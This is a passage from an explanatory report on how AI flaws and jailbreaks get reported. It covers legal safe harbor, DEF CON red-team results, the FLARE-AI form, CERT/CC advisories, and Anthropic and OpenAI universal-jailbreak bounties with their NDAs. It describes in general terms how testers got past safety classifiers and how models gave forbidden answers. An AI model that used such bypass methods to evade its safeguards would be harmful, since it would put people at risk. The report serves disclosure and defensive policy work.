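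The refusal still gave researchers an official opinion that ordinary jailbreaking probably doesn't violate section 1201. Perlmutter warned that an exemption might wrongly imply that all other testing violated it. But a court could disagree with her, and her opinion doesn't protect anyone from a contract claim or a suit under the CFAA. According to *Policy Pulse*, researchers plan to request the exemption again in the next round.

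### What the promises cover

Without an exemption, testers depend mainly on what each company promises. The wording varies a good deal:

| Policy | Security bugs | Jailbreaks | Bias tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosure policy (2025) | Covered | Testing excluded, but reports welcome | Apparently excluded |
| OpenAI's bounty rules (July 2024 version) | Covered | Covered, but unpaid | Probably covered |
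| HackerOne's statement for AI research (2026) | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) is written for ordinary weaknesses in websites and apps, such as SQL injection. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of prompts and responses, which would seem to include biased answers. Yet on the same page, Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks, with enough detail to reproduce them. The safe harbor applies only to research that follows the policy, so people who do so may have no protection for the testing behind their reports. Anthropic also decides whether the tester acted in good faith, "in our sole determination". Its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks, and private bounties of this kind can involve non-disclosure agreements.

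The July 2024 version of OpenAI's bounty rules promises safe harbor for research on the "model issues" that OpenAI refuses to pay for, including jailbreaks. The rules don't mention bias, but a biased answer is also a problem with the content of a response. OpenAI's promise is broader than Anthropic's, but it applies only to people who follow OpenAI's rules, including its confidentiality rule.

HackerOne's version is a standard text that any of its customers can adopt. The company already had a safe harbor statement for ordinary security research, and HackerOne (2026) announced one for AI research on January 20. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* protects the search for a "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", and the company's guidance for customers mentions safety bypasses. A company that adopts the statement promises not to sue testers or report them, even if they bypass technical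 safeguards. That promise would cover the section 1201 claim that Weiss had worried about.

The text probably covers bias tests as "unintended outcomes", but it also requires that the research mainly promote the safety of the AI system or "those who use such AI system". If a recruiting tool unfairly rejects applicants with foreign names, it harms the applicants rather than the recruiter who uses it. A company could use this wording to challenge a bias test.

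HackerOne also says a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and the two sides should look to common practice if they disagree. This addresses one of the main complaints in the 2024 paper. But the statement doesn't mention account suspensions, so it offers a legal safe harbor without a technical one. It also binds only the company that adopts it, so a shop that welcomes tests of its assistant can't stop the maker of the underlying model from banning the tester.

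HackerOne leaves this protection off until a customer selects it, whereas its older statement for security research is on by default for new programs. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond when CyberScoop asked for comment on the launch.

### Telling a researcher from an attacker

Vendors have a serious reason to hesitate. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon may be testing it or may want the weapon, and a monitoring system receives the same words in both cases. If a company stopped suspending accounts whose owners claimed to be researchers, attackers would make the same claim. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and companies' worries about trade secrets, and write that their proposal needs more engagement with counterarguments.

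The objection applies mostly to the technical safe harbor. A company can promise not to sue researchers without identifying them in advance. If a dispute arises, it can check whether the person reported the flaw, kept the details confidential and avoided harm. Someone who used the chatbot to commit a crime would fail that test and could still face a lawsuit or prosecution. Account enforcement is harder because the company has to act while the person is still using the system, before it knows what they will do with the answers.

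One proposal in the paper is to let universities, nonprofits or government bodies approve researchers. Each organization would be responsible for any misuse and would get its own API keys, so that the vendor could trace every request to it. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Longpre and colleagues suggest starting with the National AI Research Resource, a US program through which AI companies already give researchers computing credits. Vendors, who might favor friendly researchers, would no longer choose whom to approve, but Longpre and colleagues concede that the arrangement would work badly if vendors accepted only a few partner organizations.

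Alternatively, researchers could register their plans in advance, listing their institution, API key, timeline and the forbidden topics they intended to test. When the monitoring system flagged an account, the vendor would check whether the prompts matched the plan and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. If the vendor still suspended the account, the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer with a fixed time limit, such as 30 days.

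Registration would make lying harder, since an attacker would need an institution to vouch for them and a plan that fit their prompts. It would also exclude many of the people who have found flaws. Southen was an artist, and Uzonyi says he wasn't testing ChatGPT when he saw the apparent medical record, so he would have had no plan to register. An appeal open to everyone would help such people more, and the vendor wouldn't have to relax its monitoring, because the account could stay closed until someone had reviewed the case. But a researcher with a good case might still lose a month of work, and the reviewer would have to judge intent from much the same evidence the vendor had.

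## From DEF CON (2024) to FLARE-AI (2026): attempts at a common flaw report

A researcher with a vendor's promise of safe harbor still has to decide whether a chatbot's behavior counts as a flaw, what evidence would prove it and who should receive the report. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed common rules for this and proposed extending coordinated disclosure beyond vulnerabilities to problems such as bias. Hackers tried out the idea at DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2024, and in 2026 a larger group introduced FLARE-AI, a single form for reporting a flaw to many organizations.

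### Judging a model against its own documentation

The 2024 proposal defines a flaw as unexpected behavior "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". A person reporting a flaw would look up the intent and scope in the model card, a document that developers publish to describe a model.

The statement of intent would include a general purpose and, where possible, measurable promises. For example, the maker of a malware detector might promise that the detector flags at most one harmless file in a thousand and misses at most one malicious file in ten. The statement of scope would list known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix within a year. If it listed a model's lack of protection against prompt injection, nobody could report prompt injection as a flaw in that model.

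If a vendor wrote down beforehand how it expected its model to behave, the vendor would find it harder to reject a report by saying that the model behaved as expected. These written expectations would also give people a way to report unfair treatment. For example, if a vendor promised that its recruiting tool was free of demographic bias, evidence that the tool marked down applicants with foreign names would count as a flaw.

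The weakness is that a vendor can avoid having to accept flaw reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues mention a model from the French company Mistral whose model card was too sparse for their process. As a partial solution, they propose a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a general-purpose model for some task, the vendor would have to accept reports about that task, even if it had never advertised it. They don't specify how many people would be enough.

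A vendor would first check whether the evidence supported the claim, then whether the behavior violated the card. A reporter who disagreed with a rejection could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data from the vendor. The CVE program and the main bounty platforms already allow appeals. The vendor would keep the examples from accepted reports and rerun them on later versions, because retraining can bring back an old flaw.

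### Why one screenshot wasn't enough

In 2023, DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference, hosted a public test of chatbots that *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) calls the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time. The 2024 event, Generative Red Team 2, tested flaw reporting. Its target was OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a model that screened for harmful requests and answers. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants prepared 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

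The organizers had deliberately written a model card that overstated OLMo's abilities, claiming that it supported all common uses of a language model. Staff from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organization, judged each report on whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card.

Many participants submitted a single prompt that had gotten a harmful answer past WildGuard. In ordinary software, one working example is usually enough to prove a vulnerability. But developers expect a language model to fail sometimes, so one failure may be consistent with what they have promised.

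Suppose a card states that a filter stops 98% of requests for insulting letters. Even if this is true, someone who tries 50 requests has about a 64% chance of getting at least one letter (1 − 0.98^50), so a screenshot of that letter is very weak evidence against the card. If the same person instead writes 200 typical requests in advance and tries them all, about four should get through if the claim is true. Twelve or more would get through by chance less than once in a thousand such tests, so that result would be good evidence that the claim is false.

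The reporter also has to include the attempts that failed to produce a letter. The software at DEF CON recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't send only the examples that suited their argument. Spot checks still found several reports whose conclusions didn't match their data.

During the first day, the judges changed the payment rule to offer $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. This encouraged participants to keep going, but they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each. At the end of that day, the judges stopped paying the $50 reward for jailbreaks.

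Both the original standard and the later restriction frustrated one participant, a security engineer. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to show that a whole class of prompts got past the filter. He earned $2,350, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small early payments. They recommend that vendors reward systematic evidence but also give limited recognition to single examples.

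This standard doesn't suit some flaws. Cattell and colleagues, who had been willing to accept a report with only one example, point out that some failures are unacceptable even once. If a chatbot shows a user another person's medical record, the vendor shouldn't wait for 199 more attempts before acting. A dataset is necessary when the claim is about how often something happens, or when the vendor has promised only that a failure will be rare.

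### What went wrong at DEF CON

The judges had to treat each of the 200 reports like a small scientific paper. They sent most back at the first stage, usually because the report gave a new example of a known kind of failure. They also had to decide what counted as harmful, which could depend on the user's purpose or on local law and custom. The software gave participants no way to label each answer as harmful or harmless, and McGregor and colleagues consider such labeling the most valuable feature they could add.

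The filter was also weaker than intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the event's software prompted OLMo to try again and refuse, rather than inserting a fixed refusal. OLMo sometimes answered anyway. Participants didn't know about this setup, so many of their reports partly reflected how the organizers had connected the two models. Commercial chatbots also combine several components, so a reporter can't learn what the finished product should do from a card that describes only the language model.

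A participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The judges accepted the flaw and added a sentence to the card ruling out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues believe this substantially reduces the likelihood of harm from "responsible users". That may be true of companies that read the card before building a product, but someone who types a legal question into OLMo will get the same bad answer as before. Measuring models against their documentation makes it tempting to correct the documentation instead of the model.

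The trial also provides little evidence about the independent panel, the part of the proposal that vendors have most reason to resist. Volunteers helped participants improve their reports and discuss them with the judges, but McGregor and colleagues describe no case where an outsider overruled the vendor's side.

An organizer of both DEF CON events was enthusiastic about the hackers' work but concluded that judging reports against a model card "doesn't scale". In *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, the organizer explains that a report can expose a mistake in the card, in the tests that support it, or in the model. The tests behind OLMo's card, for instance, had gaps in their coverage of malicious code and copyright. A vendor that received a report exposing such a gap would have to add tests as well as fix the model, as would every other vendor using the same tests. The organizer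 would prefer that vendors choose from a shared list of uses and restrictions, each with its own tests, but admits that building one would be "boiling the ocean".

### From the model card to a common form

In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and a large group of specialists in AI, security and law published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They argued that a company's own tests can't find every flaw in a general-purpose model. They recommended that researchers use standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct, that vendors accept reports about a wide range of flaws and offer safe harbor, and that someone build a system for sending each report to everyone it affects.

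*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a form meant to do much of this. It uses the wider definition of a flaw, which includes violations of implied policies, so a reporter doesn't need a detailed model card, which many products lack. But a vendor can more easily dispute what its implied policy was.

Before designing the form, they compared 12 existing or proposed reporting systems. The shortest had 7 fields and the longest had 53. Only three let reporters stay anonymous. These examples give an idea of the range:

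| Form | Accepts | Total fields | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bounty form | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 7 | 4 | No |
| Google's AI bounty form | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 10–12 | 8–9 | No |
| Anthropic's vulnerability form | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 9–20 | 5 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
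| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 53 | 15 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 19 | 7 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 17–30 | 6 | Yes |

Many of the AI researchers interviewed didn't know these systems existed or couldn't tell which one to use. The forms also left out details that vendors need. For example, the name "Claude" covers several models and versions, which people can use through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. Most forms had a field for only the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms recorded whether the reporter had published the flaw or planned to, although the organizations that handle reports said this information was critical for setting priorities.

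Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations, including AI companies, security agencies, universities and bounty platforms. Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem, so the team required only six fields and showed the others when they were relevant. The experts' comments led to other changes, such as an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model. The form also has separate ratings for harm to an individual and harm to society, because behavior such as flattering users may look trivial in one conversation but matter across millions.

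### A swearing goose at three vendors

Suppose a teacher uses three companies' chatbots, all advertised as suitable for young children. She notices that they sometimes include a mild swear word when she asks for a limerick about a goose. She writes 40 ordinary requests in advance and gives them all to each chatbot. The word appears in 12 answers from the first, 9 from the second and 15 from the third.

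She begins the FLARE-AI form with three yes-or-no questions:

1. **Has the flaw already caused harm?** She answers no, since she was the only person who read the limericks.
2. **Could someone with bad intentions use it?** She answers no again.
3. **Does it involve child sexual abuse material?** The answer is no. A yes would have stopped the ordinary submission and directed her to the proper authorities, because sending such material can itself be a crime.

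She answered no to the first two questions, which makes this a hazard report, so the form omits the questions about attackers' methods. A yes to only the second question would have made it a vulnerability report, and a yes to the first would have made it an incident report.

Next she selects the three products and adds their versions and how she accessed each product. She marks one version as unknown. The form links to the companies' policies, which help her identify promises the chatbots may have broken. She describes the problem, rates the harm as low for both individuals and society, and attaches all 120 answers with a short explanation. She also states that she plans to write about the problem within 30 days.

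At the end, the software suggests recipients based on her answers, probably the three vendors and a public database of AI flaws. She can send the report to any of them or download it and send it herself. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its servers. The report is also machine-readable, so a vendor's software can sort it or convert it to the vendor's own format.

For comparison, OpenAI's form for objectionable content and the Google and Anthropic forms in the table have between 31 and 47 fields in total. The Google and Anthropic forms are for vulnerabilities, so neither has an obvious place to report a swearing goose. FLARE-AI would spare the teacher most of this work, but each vendor would still decide for itself whether to act, and no one would be responsible for getting all three to agree on a publication date. If she left out her name, the vendors couldn't ask her questions.

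The question about harm may be harder to answer than it looks. The FLARE-AI paper includes a sample report about the attack that Carlini and colleagues used to recover part of several OpenAI models. The sample lists real harm as having occurred, but it's difficult to say who was harmed, since OpenAI had agreed to the research. If the designers' own example is debatable, ordinary users will probably disagree about many cases, and their reports may go to the wrong people.

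### Whether it would work

In early sessions, security researchers used prototypes of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and missing options, and the team corrected them. This is useful evidence about the form's design, but it doesn't show whether more flaws will get fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave the effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. The consultation also drew mostly on North American and European organizations.

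An easier form could make triage slower, because when one submission can reach a dozen organizations, each may receive more weak or duplicate reports. The judges at DEF CON struggled with 200 reports even though they could talk to the participants in person. Security researchers warned the team that slightly different versions of the same prompt could flood the system, and suggested software that compares reports by meaning. The paper's list of major changes after the consultation doesn't include such a feature.

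A fair test of FLARE-AI would count fixes as well as submissions. Researchers could randomly assign people who had found comparable flaws to use either FLARE-AI or the vendors' own forms, then record how many reports reached the right team and how long the fixes took. The result would depend on the recipients. Several organizations that helped design FLARE-AI have committed to receiving reports through it, but more than a third of the vendors Piao and colleagues studied had no public channel for reports.

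### What CERT/CC and the CVE program accept

When a flaw affects many vendors, a reporter can also ask the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) to contact them. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) announced two jailbreaks that David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle had reported. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other affected seven of those eight. Nearly identical wording worked on all of them, which suggests a shared weakness.

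CERT/CC notified five of the vendors on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published its advisory on April 25. The first five had 50 days' notice, and X had 17. The advisory describes both methods in general terms and calls them low in severity on their own.

The notice is unclear about what the vendors did. Its main text states that various affected vendors sent statements and changed their services, but the section for vendors' replies contains a statement only from DeepSeek. That section has no entry for Microsoft, although Copilot is among the affected services. The main text lists DeepSeek as affected by both jailbreaks, while DeepSeek's own entry lists it as "not affected" by the first. The company considered the first a traditional jailbreak, not a weakness in its architecture, and said the "internal parameters" in the reporter's example were hallucinations. Some vendors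 may have replied privately, but the notice doesn't show which companies fixed what.

CERT/CC had already published a notice in 2019 about a way to fool Cylance's machine learning malware detector, though the flaw never got a CVE identifier, according to Cattell and colleagues. By early 2025, CERT/CC's public list included chatbot jailbreaks alongside ordinary problems such as faulty disk software.

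The CVE program is more selective. In January 2025 the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the program, discussed its AI working group's draft document on when AI flaws should get identifiers. By October the group had a draft playbook covering prompt injection and bugs in how software loads saved models. According to that month's CVE Board (2025) minutes, the group emphasized that most problems arise in applications that use AI models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, similarly argues that individual models usually should not get identifiers.

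This makes sense for a flaw like EchoLeak, where Microsoft could change the software around the model. It works less well when the weakness is in what the model has learned. If a jailbreak works on a model used in a hundred products, a hundred entries would be excessive, but an entry for one product would mislead customers of the other 99.

Companies that can assign CVE identifiers for their own products also have some choice about which flaws receive them. OpenAI's policy (2025) excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, and the company generally doesn't assign identifiers to flaws on its own servers. Since ChatGPT runs on those servers, even an ordinary security flaw there may never appear in the CVE catalog. Microsoft, by contrast, published an entry for EchoLeak although customers had nothing to install. Anthropic became able to assign identifiers for its own products on July 28, 2026, according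 to Callahan in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*.

CISA has warned US agencies not to treat the catalog as complete. In guidance from August 2026, which *Policy Pulse* quotes, it says some vulnerabilities "are excluded from receiving CVE IDs". Other databases haven't filled the gap. The AI Vulnerability Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, has only 40 visible vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

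### Sharing in private and reporting by law

Vendors can also warn one another directly. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats to their systems, potentially dangerous capabilities of their models, and vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks. This could warn competitors faster than a public notice would, without giving attackers instructions. But it leaves out vendors that aren't members, and the person who found the flaw may never learn who received the information. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, though an outsider would probably see little evidence even if developers regularly shared them under a private agreement.

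The EU's AI Act makes some reports compulsory. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many recruiting tools, to tell national authorities about serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Deadlines are shorter for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system. Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

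These duties fall on the companies, not on the people who find flaws, and they apply only after a serious incident, which involves harm such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. A jailbreak that has caused no such harm would normally not qualify. Companies also can't yet use FLARE-AI to meet these duties, because it doesn't prepare reports in the formats that regulators require.

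## Private bounties for universal jailbreaks (2024 to 2026)

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests. By July 2026 OpenAI was offering $50,000 for one. The companies choose who may take part, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that restricts what they may say about their findings. The large vendors' public bounties mostly exclude jailbreaks, and neither FLARE-AI nor CERT/CC pays for them.

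### Why vendors pay for this kind

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* why Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks. They worry about someone without scientific training who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a person would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works on one question would help only a little, while a universal jailbreak would in effect give that person a model without safeguards.

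The team illustrates this with a multi-step project. The team's most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If partial answers were useless, someone with a 60% chance at each of ten steps would complete all of them about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). Under the team's own model, which also allows for partial answers, the safeguards could still make success on long projects far less likely. But the model treats the steps as independent, and a real attacker could combine several jailbreaks or look up the missing steps elsewhere.

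Paying only for universal jailbreaks also avoids OpenAI's 2023 objection that model problems aren't discrete bugs, because a vendor can write a list of questions and check whether one jailbreak gets answers to all of them. Few people will pass this test, so the vendor can afford a large reward. OpenAI has offered its top reward only for the first universal jailbreak, which avoids the problem of duplicates. Anthropic pays for each "novel" one, so it still has to decide when two jailbreaks are really the same.

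### Anthropic's programs

Anthropic already had an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. In August 2024 it added one for flaws in a safeguard it hadn't released yet, with rewards of up to $15,000, according to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. The company kept this program closed at first to refine its procedures and answer submissions promptly, and said it planned to open it more broadly.

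The safeguard used classifiers to screen users' prompts and the model's answers for information about weapons. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against one from a model without safeguards, and the answer passed if it scored at least half as well. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours trying. They submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. No report contained passing answers to all ten questions.

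That result is less impressive than it looks, because the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a usable product. The grading was also imprecise. Some of the highest-scoring answers scored well because they were very long, and the team thought many of them were much less useful than their scores suggested. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a bug in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

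Anthropic then ran an open test from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons, and added prizes on the third day. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the results. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total and published their names.

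The open test produced a universal jailbreak within a week, while the private program had produced none in two months. This is only weak evidence that openness works better, because the tests used different questions and the open test allowed unlimited automatic grading, while most people in the private program got one retry per report. The automatic grader, a version of Claude, also refused to grade about 1% of the submissions.

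Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 in May 2025 for a new private program on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program tested the stronger protections that the company's safety policy would require for more dangerous models. On May 22 Anthropic moved the program to Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media. The program is now permanent. Anthropic pays up to $35,000, takes applications at any time, and gives participants free access to a model with its latest safeguards. The test questions are about biological threats.

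Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report what participants found in four successive systems. They call a jailbreak "high-risk" if it gets adequate answers to more than five of eight questions:

| Safeguards tested | Model | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
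| One classifier that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic's good results no longer depended on constant refusals. But one success is limited evidence that the system was harder to jailbreak. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. The comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns.

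More worryingly, according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty that nobody wins therefore shows only that one group of people failed under a particular set of rules, and a better-equipped attacker might still succeed.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI started a year after Anthropic, with a bounty for its ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get ten biology and chemistry questions answered with one prompt from a new conversation. The first team to get all ten answered with several prompts would earn $10,000. Applicants described their experience and sent a 150-word plan, and OpenAI also invited biology red teamers it already trusted.

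The company repeated the offer for later models:

| Date | Model | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | 5 | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until July 27 | Not announced | $50,000 |

For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) added a requirement that the prompt not trigger its moderation system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept that requirement but halved the number of questions and dropped the fixed $10,000 prize, leaving smaller awards to the company's discretion. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private program and doubled the top reward, without giving a reason for the increase.

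None of these announcements includes results, so they don't show whether anyone has won. Other testers have broken the same models. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, the same month OpenAI opened its bounty for that model. The institute's jailbreak may not have met OpenAI's conditions, but it suggests that an unclaimed prize would be weak evidence that the model was safe.

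### What participants may say

Participants in Anthropic's program may say that it exists and that they take part in it. They may not discuss any jailbreak they find, "even resolved ones", outside the program without Anthropic's permission. They also may not reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models or the names of other participants. The published rules set no end date for these restrictions. Anthropic may keep, share and publish the data that participants submit, without owing them anything further.

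OpenAI's rules are shorter. Its first three bounties put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA, and the 2026 program also requires one. OpenAI's announcements don't mention a time limit either, though in its public bug bounty it had aimed to let people publish within 90 days.

A jailbreak that a participant finds for Claude is quite likely to work on Google's Gemini too, since the two jailbreaks that the CERT Coordination Center published in 2025 worked on most of the leading chatbots with almost the same wording. Yet neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists an exception for warning another vendor. Anthropic's rules, taken literally, require the participant to get Anthropic's consent before telling Google. The contracts may be less restrictive than the public summaries.

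There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Until the vendor blocks a universal jailbreak, anyone who has it can use it to get answers to many dangerous questions. Proof that a jailbreak works is also dangerous, because the most convincing proof is a detailed answer about a weapon. Secrecy may still make sense after a fix, because an attacker who read about the old jailbreak might be able to work out a new one.

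These arguments justify withholding prompts and answers, but they are much less convincing for everything else. Anthropic has published general descriptions of the strategies that beat its open test and of two kinds of attack on its older classifiers. It evidently thinks such descriptions do little harm, but participants need its permission to publish them. The arguments are weakest against privately warning another vendor. Each additional recipient could leak the jailbreak, but that vendor's users remain exposed until someone tells it.

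### The complaint from two testers

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who find dangerous jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the nonprofit MATS Research, has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI before release and for governments afterward. Anthropic has also thanked FAR.AI for testing its classifiers. Organizations like FAR.AI might get more work if vendors adopted the essay's proposals, but Gleave's ties to the vendors also give him a reason to be polite about them.

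Barton-Cooper and Gleave's first complaint is that most outsiders have nowhere to report jailbreaks. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to do so, and that the bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks were open only to people the companies had accepted. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. To get attention for a finding, Barton-Cooper and Gleave often had to contact people they knew at a company, which most researchers can't do.

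In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, using the email address that the company's bounty program gives for model problems. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. xAI may have acted on the report without telling him, but neither he nor anyone deciding whether to rely on the model had a way of knowing whether it did.

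Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence, because a written record that a company knew about a danger could later help prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this happened at xAI, and a small or disorganized safety team would explain the silence just as well.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave somewhat overstate the lack of ways to report jailbreaks, since anyone may email Anthropic about one, though without payment or clear legal protection. Anthropic has also opened a program for cyber jailbreaks that requires no NDA, and they would like it to do the same for weapons.

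In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google says it prefers its feedback buttons to a jailbreak bounty because the buttons automatically record the details its safety teams need. It also argues that fixing these problems takes long-term work by several kinds of specialists.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They also tried the buttons, and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but gets no acknowledgment and has nowhere to explain a method that works on hundreds of questions. A separate form for legal complaints comes with a warning that Google may take no action. The buttons are much better suited to reporting one disturbing answer than a universal jailbreak. Google seems to have recognized that it needed something more, since Brown and Jaycox wrote in 2024 that it planned to give grants to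 selected researchers to study jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that the bounties' NDAs can silence participants indefinitely and make it legally unclear whether participants may warn a second vendor. They think the NDAs protect the companies' reputations more than the public. The NDAs may also drive away skilled people. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, one commenter on Hacker News wrote that the subject was within their interests but "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Some researchers post their jailbreaks on X instead.

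The vendors also grade the reports and have an incentive to be strict, since a confirmed universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Anthropic reserves the right to judge submissions by its "sole criteria and discretion". In its open test, all four winners got answers to every question, but Anthropic decided that only one had a universal jailbreak. Nobody outside the company could check that decision, though it may well have been right, and Anthropic paid the other three anyway.

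Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that participants can't see the rubric, the list of points an answer must contain. This isn't quite true of Anthropic's later campaigns, in which Cunningham and colleagues gave participants sample questions with their rubrics. Anthropic has also published several defeats of its own safeguards, despite the incentive to hide failures. OpenAI has published less about its bounties, so the complaint is harder to answer in its case.

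### What should exist before a program opens

In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post on how to run such programs. It discusses how well the methods for reporting ordinary vulnerabilities suit "safeguard bypasses", a term that includes jailbreaks, and covers both bounties and programs that only take reports. The advice draws partly on AISI's experience judging a large contest run by the company Gray Swan, in which participants attacked AI agents.

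The agencies want a developer to have mature security management and a working disclosure process before it opens a program. Without these, it may mishandle the reports it receives, according to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*. The developer should also look for weaknesses itself and deal with them before opening the program. If it pays outsiders to find flaws that a week of internal testing would have revealed, it wastes their time and its own money.

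Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists two further principles. A program needs a clearly defined scope, so that participants know what counts as success. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing conversations. A fixed list of questions satisfies the first principle fairly well. The second was missing when Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, and he had no way to follow his report.

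The agencies supported these programs but warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work and that having a program doesn't by itself make a model safer. They left the most disputed questions open, including how public a program should be, how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, and how companies should cooperate when one attack works on several models. Their advice doesn't settle whether an NDA should ever expire, but it suggests that a company should be able to answer its safety email before it announces a bounty.

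### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want vendors to make four changes right away:

- **Narrower NDAs.** These would still cover full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could warn governments and other affected vendors.
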